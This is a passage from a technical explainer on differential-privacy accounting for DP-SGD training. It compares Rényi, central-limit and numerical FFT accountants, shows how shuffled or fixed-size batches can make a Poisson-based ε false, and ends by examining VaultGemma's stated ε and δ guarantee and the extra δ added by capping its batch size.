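The alarm goes off mostly when Ann is in the batch and the noise happens to push in the same direction. These coincidences are rare, but a δ as small as 10⁻⁷ depends on rare events. The skewness of the total loss is about 0.12, fifteen times that of the MNIST run, and the normal approximation leaves it out. The approximation improves with more steps, but a large number of steps doesn't by itself make it safe to use.

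The Rényi accountant overestimates ε, which is the safe direction, for a related reason. Raising the order stops helping past about 2σ² ln(1/q), which is only 8.8 here. The best whole-number order is 8, and dividing ln(1/δ) by such a small number leaves a large ε.

Adding corrections to the bell curve helps, though not reliably. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, test an Edgeworth approximation, which adjusts the normal curve for skewness and for the weight of the tails. Their application is an image generator that draws on private pictures while it generates, but the mathematics is that of DP-SGD. Each of 50,000 generated images uses a random 25 of 50,000 private ones, giving 50,000 sampled Gaussian steps with q = 0.0005. At δ = 10⁻⁵ they find:

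| Noise multiplier | Edgeworth estimate of ε | Numerical lower and upper values | Rényi upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.299 | 0.049 to 0.299 | 0.36 |
| 0.64 | 1.68 | 1.44 to 1.69 | 2.63 |
| 0.48 | 5.33 | 6.05 to 6.29 | 7.81 |
| 0.35 | 23.0 | 25.5 to 25.7 | 48.8 |

The noise multipliers are the reciprocals of the Gaussian parameters in the paper. The Edgeworth estimate is very accurate in the first two rows. In the last two rows, it falls below even the lower numerical value and understates the certified ε by 10 to 15%. Cheng and colleagues use it only as a quick check and report the certified figure.

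### Adding up the losses on a grid

Numerical accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss, without using moments or a Gaussian approximation. The total is the sum of the losses from each training step, so if the steps are independent, its distribution is the convolution of the per-step distributions. Each gradient depends on earlier outputs, but treating the steps as independent is still safe if the accountant uses the worst-case distribution for each step.

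The method of Gopi and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Write down the loss of one step. It is ln(1 + q(e^U − 1)), where U is the loss of the same Gaussian step without sampling. U is normal with variance 1/σ². Its mean is 1/(2σ²) if Ann is in the batch, which has probability q, and −1/(2σ²) if she isn't.
2. Truncate. Keep only losses between −L and L, for a suitable limit L.
3. Discretise. Divide that range into cells of width h and move the probability in each cell to its midpoint. Then shift the whole grid slightly, so that the average loss is exactly what it was before.
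4. Convolve. A fast Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so raising each transformed value to the power T handles all T identical steps at once. Transforming back gives the distribution of the total.
5. Read off delta. For each ε, average (1 − e^(ε−Y))₊ over the grid.

In the MNIST run, the privacy loss of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.0025 and is never below ln(0.99), or about −0.01. If the user tolerates an error of 0.01 in ε and 10⁻⁸ in delta, the error theorem gives an L of about 3.4 and an h of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. That makes roughly 220,000 grid points, which a laptop can process quickly.

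The small shift in step 3 makes such a coarse grid possible. Rounding moves each loss by up to h/2. If all 10,000 errors had the same sign, the total would be off by 0.15, which is too much to be useful when ε is 0.95. Because the shift preserves the average, the errors behave like a random walk and mostly cancel. The theorem bounds their sum by 0.01, except with a small probability that is counted in the error in delta.

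The grid's range, from −L to L, must also be wide enough. A Fourier transform treats the grid as a circle, so a total loss just above L reappears near −L. Strong evidence against Ann would then be counted as strong evidence in her favour and left out of delta. Gopi and colleagues prove that the absolute value of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm's privacy loss exceeds ε + 2 with probability at most 4δ/3, so a rough upper bound on ε, for example from a Rényi accountant, is enough to choose a safe L.

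Outright disclosure is an infinite privacy loss, which doesn't need to be placed on the grid. If step i has an infinite loss with probability δᵢ, the accountant sets that probability aside, convolves the finite losses, and at the end adds back the total probability of an infinite loss, 1 − (1 − δ₁)…(1 − δ_T). This is the same formula as for the faulty program with the public log, so a numerical accountant still counts real leaks in full. It also handles algorithms whose losses have no finite moments, for which Rényi accounting gives no guarantee. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) mentions one example, a variant of DP-SGD that uses random projections to speed up clipping.

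### Rounding up for a certified bound

The grid distribution above can err in either direction, so Gopi and colleagues get a guarantee afterwards by adjusting ε and delta by the proven error. The alternative is to round pessimistically each time, so that the computed delta is too large at every ε.

The obvious method, which Meiser and Mohammadi introduced in 2018 as "privacy buckets", moves all the probability in each cell to the cell's upper end. This never understates the privacy loss, but on the MNIST grid it overstates it by about h/2 at every step, or 0.15 over the run. The certified ε would then be about 1.10, which is worse than the Rényi result.

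Doroshenko and colleagues found a better method, which treats delta as a function of e^ε. This function is always convex, so a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. They compute the exact delta of one step at each grid value and join the points with straight lines. The resulting curve corresponds to a valid privacy loss distribution whose values all lie on the grid. This distribution is the best possible choice because any other safe distribution on that grid has an equal or larger delta everywhere.

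Connecting the dots splits the probability in each cell between the cell's two ends, instead of moving it all to the upper one. On the MNIST grid, this cuts the error in ε from 0.15 to less than 0.0001.

This makes much coarser grids usable. With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Doroshenko and colleagues used cells about 67 times wider than those in Google's existing accountant and got comparable estimates about 300 times faster. Compared with the Microsoft implementation of Gopi and colleagues' method, they could use cells nearly seven times wider.

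Rounding in the optimistic direction gives a lower value for ε, which shows how much error the grid has introduced but is not a privacy guarantee. There is no single best choice of lower estimate. In the image-generator table, the lower and upper values differ by about 0.25 in the top rows. Cheng and colleagues used cells of width 10⁻⁵, and 50,000 roundings by half a cell add up to 0.25. Most of the error is probably in the lower values, since the Edgeworth estimates in those rows agree with the upper ones.

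### Running time and the allowed error

A Rényi accountant only multiplies ρ by T, so it takes the same time for ten steps as for ten million. A numerical accountant takes longer as T grows, because it needs more grid points.

*Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) reduces that growth by changing the grid as steps accumulate. The total loss is small at first, so the grid can cover a short range but needs narrow cells. As the loss grows, the grid must cover a wider range but can use wider cells. The two-stage method combines about √T steps on a short, fine grid, then combines √T copies of the result on a long, coarse one. For the MNIST run, this means combining 100 steps, then 100 copies of the result. With more stages, the computation grows only as a power of log T.

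The table compares these methods with an earlier one by Koskela and Honkela for identical steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. The third column shows how much the computation grows from the MNIST run to a run of 100 epochs on a billion records, which takes 167 million steps at the same lot size. Both runs use the same allowed errors and range of ε.

| Method | Growth with T | Cost multiplied by | Effect of the allowed error in delta |
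|---|---|---|---|
| Koskela and Honkela | T^1.5 | 2.2 million | proportional to 1/δ_error |
| Doroshenko and colleagues | T | 16,700 | no explicit analysis |
| Gopi and colleagues | T^0.5 | 129 | √ln(1/δ_error) |
| Ghazi and colleagues, two stages | T^0.25 | 11 | √ln(1/δ_error) |

Ghazi and colleagues estimate that the growth in the second row is linear. In practice, the wide cells offset much of this growth.

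For large datasets, the last column matters at least as much as the growth with T, because a billion records require a tiny delta and an even smaller error in it. Tightening δ_error from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ makes the oldest method 100 times slower, but adds only about 12% to the running time of the later two. Halving the allowed error in ε has a larger effect on those two, doubling their running time.

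The measured speed-ups depend on the settings. Gopi and colleagues report that their method was a few orders of magnitude faster than the earlier software, which became unstable beyond 2,000 steps in their test. The two-stage method was 2.66 times faster than theirs for 65,536 sampled Gaussian steps, and this advantage increases with the number of steps.

### Numerical error is another delta

An accountant's numerical error adds to δ, so it has to be far below δ, which itself has to be far below 1/n. If the software returns δ = 10⁻⁹ and may be off by 10⁻⁹, the smallest δ that is safe to claim is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

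Truncation errors add up over the steps, like the per-step deltas in the old composition theorems. The error theorem of Gopi and colleagues limits the sum over all steps, so for the MNIST settings above each step may contribute only about 10⁻¹³. A slightly larger L is enough to meet this limit because Gaussian tails are very thin. Cheng and colleagues cut off tails with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 × 10⁻²², and add the removed probability to delta.

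Floating-point error is harder to remove. Computers store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and a Fourier transform combines all the grid values. Rounding errors from the large probabilities in the middle therefore spread to the tail, where the true values may be 10⁻¹² or less. A finer grid doesn't reduce this error and may increase it by adding operations.

Gopi and colleagues leave floating-point error out of their theorem because it is negligible for the deltas they care about. They expect it to become the main source of error at deltas around 10⁻¹¹, given a resolution of 10⁻¹⁵ and about 10,000 grid points. They checked this on Gaussian noise without sampling, where the answer is known, and their bounds stopped being meaningful below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Their software accepts only deltas above 10⁻¹⁰.

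Doroshenko and colleagues write that Gopi and colleagues had numerical problems at a delta of about 10⁻⁹, which is higher than the 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in that test. They saw no such problems in their own software with similar settings, even at 10⁻¹². They estimate that its error is below 10⁻¹¹, based on a resolution of about 10⁻¹⁶ and fewer than 10,000 grid points, but stress that this is a heuristic and not a formal guarantee. A "certified" upper bound from such software therefore accounts for discretisation and truncation errors, but not for the computer's rounding errors.

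These limits don't matter for MNIST, but a dataset of a billion records calls for a delta of about 10⁻¹¹. The software of Gopi and colleagues does not accept a delta that small, and the heuristic error estimate for the other program is at least as large as the delta itself.

Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Randomized Approach to Tight Privacy Accounting* that this range matters because datasets such as LAION-5B already hold billions of records. For 1,200 Gaussian steps with σ = 70, they found that the Fourier method's upper bound became worse than the moments accountant's once delta fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Upper bounds based on the central limit theorem were loose at every delta. Without the safety margin, the estimates from the Fourier and central limit methods were indistinguishable from the exact curve.

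Wang and colleagues propose to make such estimates usable by checking them before any result is released. A randomised test simulates the privacy loss to check whether the estimated (ε, δ) holds, and if the test fails, the program releases nothing. The test can wrongly accept a bad estimate, and that risk also counts towards delta. They prove that the procedure is (ε, δ/τ)-private if, whenever the true delta exceeds δ/τ, the test accepts with probability at most δ/τ. Here τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.9, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ supports a guarantee of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

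When δ is very small, a Rényi accountant is a simpler way to avoid the floating-point problem. It works with ln δ directly, so it handles 10⁻³⁰ as easily as 10⁻⁵. For the MNIST run at δ = 10⁻¹¹, the tighter conversion gives an ε of about 1.70, only 5% above the central-limit value of 1.61.

### Choosing an accountant

Rényi accounting has other uses that the numerical methods have not replaced. Doroshenko and colleagues point out that their kind of accounting, like the 2016 moments accountant, assumes that nobody changes the noise level or the number of steps in response to earlier outputs. Rényi methods exist for cases where these do change. Riess and colleagues note that some techniques for tracking each person's privacy loss separately, and for tuning training settings privately, rely entirely on Rényi bounds. For one way of forming batches, a Rényi accountant gives a smaller ε than the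 numerical ones.

Most practitioners will use the accountant their training library provides. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announces version 1.0 of Google's library for private training, whose components helped to train the language model VaultGemma. The library builds on Google's separate accounting library, which contains the connect-the-dots method. The paper describes noise calibration "as tight as possible" but does not specify a default accountant or grid. Opacus, the PyTorch equivalent, has offered Rényi, central-limit and numerical accountants. On the benchmark above, these would give ε values of 2.05, 0.90 and about 1.16 respectively for the same training run, and the central-limit value is wrong.

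A published ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which accountant was used. Cheng and colleagues set a good example by listing the sampling model, the type of neighbours, q, the number of steps, δ, the grid spacing, the truncation limit and the numerical precision. With that list, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the numerical error is small enough for the dataset's size.

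## Training runs whose batches are not drawn as the proof assumes

Every ε given so far for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues adopted this assumption "for ease of analysis", but trainers usually shuffle the data instead.

For the MNIST run, Poisson sampling gives an ε of about 0.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the trainer instead shuffles the 60,000 images once and keeps that order for all 100 epochs, the same noise gives an ε of 13.2. Figures without a cited source again come directly from the formulas.

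### Why trainers shuffle

Poisson sampling has to fetch records from anywhere in the dataset at every step, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. The batch size also varies. In the MNIST run, it averages 600 with a standard deviation of 24. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable DP-SGD* that this variation is awkward because JAX recompiles its program whenever the input's shape changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. Opacus's Poisson sampling works well only for datasets with fast random access. As far as Chua and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used Poisson sampling for DP-SGD on a massive dataset.

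Shuffling avoids both problems, and ordinary training pipelines already do it. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), which audits shuffled training, leading implementations often shuffle but report the guarantee that Poisson sampling would have given.

The largest datasets may not be fully shuffled. Common data loaders keep a buffer of records, pick one at random, and replace it with the next record from the file. With a billion records, a buffer of 100,000 and batches of 600, an epoch has 1.7 million batches, but a record usually leaves the buffer within a few hundred batches of entering it. An attacker who knows the order of the file therefore knows roughly when each record was used. Chua and colleagues say that such loaders need their own privacy analysis.

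### How a shuffled batch gives a record away

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) first showed a substantial privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling, for a single epoch. *Scalable DP-SGD* extends the result to several epochs. It compares Poisson sampling with keeping the data in a fixed order, shuffling once for the whole run, and reshuffling every epoch. Two datasets count as neighbours if one is the other with a record zeroed out, because adding a record would make the batches unequal in size.

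The lower bound on the privacy loss comes from one pair of neighbouring datasets. In the first, Ann's record contributes +1 to the sum of its batch and every other record contributes −1. In the second, her record is blank and contributes 0. A batch of b records without hers sums to −b. The batch with her record sums to −b + 2 in the first dataset and −b + 1 in the second. One batch therefore has a higher sum than the rest in both datasets, and the attacker only has to judge whether the difference is 2 or 1. Under Poisson sampling, a blank record does not make its batch stand out in this way, because the number of other records in the batch varies.

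The attacker measures each noisy sum upwards from −b and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold C. With S batches in one epoch, the chances of an alarm are

with Ann's record: 1 − Φ((C − 2)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(S−1)

with a blank: 1 − Φ((C − 1)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(S−1).

By the definition of differential privacy, δ is at least the first probability minus e^ε times the second, whatever C is.

If the order stays the same for E epochs, Ann is always in the same position, so the attacker can add up the sums for each position across epochs. Her signal grows by a factor of E but the noise by only √E, which is equivalent to replacing σ with σ/√E. In the MNIST run, her signal is then 100 clipping lengths against noise of 40, whereas under Poisson sampling the noise would be 400.

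A new shuffle every epoch is harder to analyze. Chua and colleagues divide the possible values of the largest sum into narrow ranges and compute the probability that it falls in each range for both datasets. They then combine the epochs with a numerical accountant. Grouping values into ranges only discards information, so the result is a valid lower bound.

The table applies this pair of datasets to the MNIST run and to the benchmark used earlier to compare accountants (q = 10⁻³, σ = 0.8, 10,000 steps). The benchmark's Poisson figure comes from *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024).

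| How batches are formed | MNIST run, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Benchmark, ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| New shuffle every epoch | about 1.1 or more | at least 6.7 |
| One shuffle for the whole run | 13.2 | 27.7 |
| Fixed order, no shuffle | 13.2 | 27.7 |

The 1.1 figure is a normal approximation for this pair of datasets. The 6.7 figure comes from attacking a single epoch, and the other nine epochs can only raise it. Reshuffling every epoch may come close to Poisson sampling at the MNIST run's high noise, but it clearly doesn't at σ = 0.8. Shuffling only once adds almost no privacy in either run, because a signal strong enough to matter also reveals its batch.

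### A false guarantee, and the Criteo experiments

If a training run shuffles its data, an ε computed for Poisson sampling can be too small, which makes the reported privacy guarantee false. This is a more serious error than using a loose accountant, which overstates ε but still gives a valid guarantee.

Chua and colleagues measured the practical effect on the Criteo dataset, which records whether someone clicked on each of about 46 million online ads. They trained a network with 78 million parameters to predict the clicks. They set ε = 5 and δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is one over the roughly 37 million training examples, so nδ was 1. Batch sizes ranged from 1,024 to 262,144, and training lasted one or five epochs.

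For one epoch with batches of 65,536, Poisson sampling meets this guarantee with σ of roughly 0.55, while shuffling needs at least about 1.0. If the trainer shuffles but uses σ = 0.55, the true ε at the stated δ is about 11. At ε = 5, the attack above already shows that δ is more than 0.01, so nδ is over 350,000 instead of 1, and the stated δ is too small by the same factor. The noise is still Gaussian, so no record is released in the clear.

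At equal noise, Poisson sampling and reshuffling every epoch gave models of similar quality. At strict values of ε, shuffling did worse when it used the noise required by its own lower bound. Shuffling may need more noise than that, so this comparison favours it.

Without noise or clipping, Poisson sampling did somewhat worse. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because it never picks about 37% of the examples in a one-epoch run. They did not see this disadvantage in private training.

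Chua and colleagues tried ε values up to 256 and found that the ranking eventually reverses, with Poisson sampling needing more noise than shuffling. A likely reason is that shuffling uses each record exactly once per epoch, while Poisson sampling uses about a quarter of the records at least twice. A privacy figure computed for Poisson sampling can therefore be true of a shuffled run when the guarantee is weak, but it is often false at the smaller ε values people want to report.

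For a run that has already used shuffled batches, the safe choice is to report the fixed-order value. Chua and colleagues tested the best general upper bounds for one shuffled epoch and found that, for batches of 2,048 or more, they were no better than assuming no shuffling. In the Criteo example, reporting the fixed-order value makes little difference, because a fixed order needs σ of about 1.1 and shuffling needs at least 1.0.

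### Batches of fixed size

Another way to keep batch sizes constant is to draw exactly b of the n records afresh at every step. Lebeda and colleagues show that when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, these fixed-size batches need exactly twice as much noise as Poisson sampling with q = b/n. Many people have treated the two methods as interchangeable.

Under Poisson sampling, Ann joins a batch without displacing anyone, so if she contributes +1, the sum moves by 1. When the batch size is fixed, she replaces someone else, and if the others all contribute −1, the sum moves by 2. For the MNIST run, this doubling has the same effect as halving σ from 4 to 2, and ε rises from 0.95 to about 2.2.

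On the benchmark the effect is drastic:

| δ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, fixed-size batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |

Allowing a thousand times more delta leaves most of the gap in place. The benchmark is near a turning point, where a small reduction in noise makes ε rise sharply. At low sampling rates, the turning point is at σ slightly below 1 with Poisson sampling and slightly below 2 with fixed-size batches, so a σ of 0.8 is barely enough for Poisson sampling and far too low for fixed-size batches.

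### When the worst case changes between steps

Privacy accountants usually compute the worst case for one step, on the assumption that it is still the worst case when the step repeats. Lebeda and colleagues give a small counterexample. Ann's record is in the batch half the time. An algorithm outputs one bit, which is 1 with probability 3/4 if the batch contains her record and 0 with probability 3/4 if it doesn't.

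After one round, the privacy inequality is hardest to satisfy with Ann's dataset on the left, for every ε ≥ 0. After two rounds, at ε = 0.29, that order requires a δ of 0.167, but swapping the datasets requires 0.229. Software that checks only the first order would therefore report a δ that is too small. Google's accounting library computes δ for both orders and uses the larger. Lebeda and colleagues searched widely for a similar reversal with Gaussian noise and found none, but they have no proof that it can't happen.

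The proper tool is a dominating pair, which is two distributions P and Q whose δ at every ε is at least as large as the δ between the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. This must hold for negative values of ε too, although nobody reports them, because a step with a negative privacy loss cancels part of the loss from other steps. If P and Q dominate one step, T independent copies of them dominate T steps.

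Replacing a record makes such a pair harder to find, because two records' gradients now matter and both change during training. At one step Ann's gradient may stand out while the replacement's resembles everybody else's, and at the next step the reverse may be true. Checking each direction for the whole run and taking the larger result can therefore miss a mixture of the two directions across steps that is worse than either alone. Lebeda and colleagues show this with Laplace noise.

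They also correct an earlier claim by Koskela and colleagues that Poisson sampling and fixed-size batches have the same privacy curve under replacement. Koskela and colleagues had considered datasets in which all records except Ann's are zero. Those datasets are the worst case for Poisson sampling, but with fixed-size batches, datasets whose other records are −1 are worse, because Ann's record takes the place of one of them when it is drawn.

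### Where a Rényi accountant beats the numerical ones

Numerical accountants can handle fixed-size batches under replacement, but they need a single pair of distributions that gives a valid bound at every ε. For one step, the worst case at positive ε is that Ann's gradient stands out from the others in the batch, while at negative ε it is that her replacement's does. The accountants join these two cases into an artificial pair that covers both, then compose it T times. The resulting bound is valid but loose, and it gets looser as the steps add up.

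A Rényi accountant has to bound only one number at each order α, so it can use a less pessimistic pair. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, worked out the best such pair for the standard bound. It depends on three gradients: Ann's, the replacement's and that of the record they displace. Ann's is at the maximum distance, twice the clipping limit, from each of the other two, so the three form an isosceles triangle. The accountant searches over the distance between the other two, then adds up the bounds over all steps and converts the total to (ε, δ) as usual.

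These are some of Bok's results for a sampling rate of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | Steps | ε, Bok's Rényi accountant | ε, numerical accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 13.77 | 10.27 |
| 2 | 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 15.83 | 18.16 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2.37 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 64,000 | 3.22 | 3.28 |

The Rényi accountant gives a lower ε than the numerical accountants when there are many steps and σ is at least 2. It gives a higher one at σ = 1 throughout Bok's tables, and usually in short runs. The largest relative gap against it is at σ = 3, a sampling rate of 0.0025, 250 steps and δ = 10⁻⁸, where it gives 0.58 and the numerical accountants give 0.18. For the MNIST settings, the paper's limiting formulas give about 2.4 against 2.6.

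The advantage tends to grow as δ shrinks, which helps with large datasets. In the row with σ = 4 and 8,000 steps, lowering δ to 10⁻⁸ increases the saving from 7% to 8%.

Both kinds of accountant give valid guarantees here, so a trainer can run both and report the smaller ε. The true ε may be even lower, because Bok's search covers cases that clipping rules out. When Ann's gradient is as far as possible from the other two, clipping forces those two to be identical, but the search also includes triangles in which they differ.

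This result is consistent with the earlier finding that numerical accountants are tighter for Poisson sampling when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. In that case both kinds of accountant use the same exact worst-case pair, and the Rényi accountant loses information only in the conversion to δ.

### Random allocation

The most promising replacement for shuffling is random allocation, in which each record takes part in exactly k of t steps, chosen at random and independently of all other records. With k = 1 and one epoch of t steps, this is balls-and-bins sampling, where each record is assigned to one random batch, like a ball thrown into a row of bins.

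As with shuffling, each record is used once per epoch, but Ann's position no longer affects where the other records go. A blank record therefore doesn't leave the gap that would give it away in a shuffled batch. An attacker who subtracts everyone else's contributions sees only noise in every batch if Ann's record is blank. If it is real, one batch, unknown to the attacker, also contains a signal of one clipping length.

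Batch sizes still vary a little. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls random allocation the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling, and notes that practitioners cap the batches at a maximum size. It also warns that the Poisson bound can fail for samplers that look similar but make a record's appearances cluster, so that being in one batch makes it more likely to be in others. This can happen even though the chance of being in any given batch is unchanged. In one example with only four steps, the bound is too small by a factor of 3.4.

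*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that, under the most accurate analysis for Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings at the same noise and expected batch size. Under random allocation, Ann is in one of M batches and the attacker doesn't know which, so the likelihood ratio for the epoch is the average of the M batches' ratios. The accountant therefore has to add likelihood ratios, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms.

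van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derive formulas that a person can evaluate without such software. For one epoch they prove (0, δ)-differential privacy, with a δ that shrinks as 1/√M. Their conditions require σ to be at least √(3/ln M).

In their worked example, σ = 1 and 11.4 million records in 1.14 million batches are enough to reach δ = 0.01, which they call meaningful privacy. That guarantee looks very weak by the test used throughout this comparison, because nδ is 114,000.

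That number greatly overstates the privacy risk of the training. Their formula for large M puts the exact δ at about 0.0005, so the proven bound is about twenty times too large. For Gaussian noise, δ is also largest at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01, a normal approximation puts it below 10⁻¹⁵. For a dataset of this size, a numerical privacy curve is much more informative than the closed formula.

The formula also weakens quickly over several epochs because δ roughly adds up. Van Dijk and Ertan prove that the privacy loss actually grows with the square root of the number of epochs, but their result holds only in the limit of very large M.

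### A noise floor for every sampler

No choice of sampler makes very low noise private. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves this for one shuffled epoch of M batches, using an attacker who looks only at the largest reading. The largest of M pure-noise readings averages at most √(2 ln M) standard deviations, while Ann's signal is 1/σ standard deviations. If σ is below

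1/√(2 ln M),

her batch tends to rise above the noise. The attacker then catches her at least half the time, with a false positive rate of at most 1/√(4π ln M), or 11.5% for 390 batches.

The same lower bound applies to balls-and-bins sampling. It also applies to Poisson sampling, but the attacker's provable advantage there is about 37% smaller because Ann may never enter a batch.

The floor on σ falls only slightly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k and 0.17 for the 5.8 billion image-text pairs of LAION-5B. Privacy is already very poor at the floor. For CIFAR-10 in shuffled batches of 128, with σ = 0.29 and δ = 1/n, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. For the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k in batches of 4,096, ε is at least 28.8 after one epoch. It is higher for the larger dataset partly because δ = 1/n is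 stricter when n is larger.

Even this much noise reduced accuracy substantially in the paper's experiments. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy was 80.1% without noise and 40.4% with noise at the floor. Poisson sampling gave almost the same figures. With batches of 512, accuracy fell much less, from 70.5% to 59.8%. The training settings had been tuned without noise, so better private accuracy is surely possible.

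Well-designed private training uses far more noise than the floor requires, so the floor mainly rules out settings with unrealistically little noise. The MNIST run, for example, used a σ of 4, and its floor is 0.33. However, a σ above the floor does not guarantee a small ε. The benchmark's σ of 0.8 is three times its floor of 0.27, yet ten epochs in a single shuffled order still have an ε of 27.7.

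## VaultGemma: a delta of about one in nine billion for trillions of tokens

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *VaultGemma*, the model's technical report. They drew batches by Poisson sampling with a capped batch size, a method Chua and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

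VaultGemma's training set has about nine billion records, so its delta of about one in nine billion is less cautious than it looks. Figures without a cited source come from the published settings and the formulas.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| One record | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps (T) | 100,000 |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
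| Noise multiplier (σ) | 0.614 |
| Neighbouring datasets | one sequence zeroed out |
| Accountant | Google's privacy loss distribution accountant |

The noise considerably lowered the model's quality. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a short passage, VaultGemma scores 39%, while Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scores 61%. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues rate VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

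### How many sequences there are

Dividing 13 trillion tokens by 1,024 tokens per sequence gives n of about 12.7 billion sequences, so nδ is about 1.4. This n is an estimate because neither the technical report nor Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card states the number of sequences. Repeating the accounting requires that number, since it determines the sampling rate. The function *jax_privacy.accounting.truncated_dpsgd_event* in Google's JAX-Privacy library requires both the number of examples and the batch cap as inputs.

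The published noise level suggests a slightly smaller n. With 12.7 billion sequences, σ = 0.614 would give a δ of only about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ at ε = 2, a quarter of the stated value, so Google could have used less noise. With 9.8 billion sequences, or 10 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is almost exactly 1/n. Google may therefore have set δ to 1/n for a 10-trillion-token dataset and rounded it up to the stated 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would make nδ 1.07. The calculation treats the occasional large loss separately from the rest, as for the accountants' benchmark, and is accurate to a few percent.

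Either way, δ is close to 1/n, which is far weaker than the usual standard of keeping δ well below 1/n. An algorithm that published each sequence with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would release about one sequence per run on average.

VaultGemma's noise is Gaussian, so its failures are much milder. If n is 9.8 billion and every sequence is as exposed as the worst case, the expected number of sequences with a privacy loss above 2 is about six, and the expected number with a loss above 5 is about 0.000003. Google could also have quoted a stricter δ of 10⁻¹² for the same model, which would give an nδ of about 0.01 and an ε of about 3.

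That is a larger increase in ε than the MNIST run needed for a similar reduction in δ, because VaultGemma has much less noise. With σ = 0.614, the noise on the sum of gradients is smaller than the most that one sequence can contribute. A sequence enters four or five batches during the run, and if an attacker knew which ones, ε would be at least 25. The actual guarantee is stronger because a given sequence has only about a one in 20,000 chance of entering any particular batch.

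This makes correct sampling essential. In Google's blog post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the team first loaded the data in uniform batches and later switched to Poisson sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise.

### What a cap on the batch adds to delta

Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size B because TPU chips need batches of a fixed size. The program pads smaller batches with dummy examples of zero weight and drops some records from larger ones.

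The dummy examples add nothing to the sum of gradients, so they don't affect privacy. Dropping records does affect it, because once a batch is full, Ann's record can displace someone else's. Her record can then have twice the usual effect, as with batches of fixed size.

Chua and colleagues deal with this by comparing the capped run with an uncapped one. The two are identical unless at least one batch overflows. Let Ψ be the chance that a single batch exceeds B. Over T steps, the chance of any overflow is at most TΨ, so the probability of any set of outputs S differs between the two runs by at most TΨ. On D, this gives

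Pr[capped run on D ∈ S] ≤ Pr[uncapped run on D ∈ S] + TΨ.

The uncapped run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so its probability on D is at most e^ε times its probability on D′, plus δ. Going back from the uncapped to the capped run on D′ costs another TΨ, which e^ε multiplies. The total delta is therefore at most

δ + T(1 + e^ε)Ψ.

The new term grows with the number of steps, T, like the per-step deltas in the old composition theorems. For VaultGemma, T(1 + e^ε) is about 840,000.

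The batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, which is the square root of the average size. A cap 1% above the average is 7.2 standard deviations away, and one 2% above is 14.4 away. Both sound very safe, but only the second is:

| Cap (B) | Above the average | Delta added by the cap | Compared with the stated δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 523,169 | 1% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 times as large |
| 524,288 | 1.2% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | about 1% |
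| 528,349 | 2% | 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ | practically nothing |

With the 1% cap, the theorem could certify only a δ of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, and nδ would be around 3,000.

The middle row is probably the cap that Google used. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, for a total of 524,288 sequences per step. They also report that padding made up less than 2% of a batch, which is consistent with this cap. The added delta is almost exactly 1% of 1/n for a 10-trillion-token dataset, so the team may have chosen the average batch size to meet a 1% allowance. A cap about 1.3% above the average would satisfy even the much stricter allowance that Chua and colleagues suggested, one hundred-thousandth of δ.

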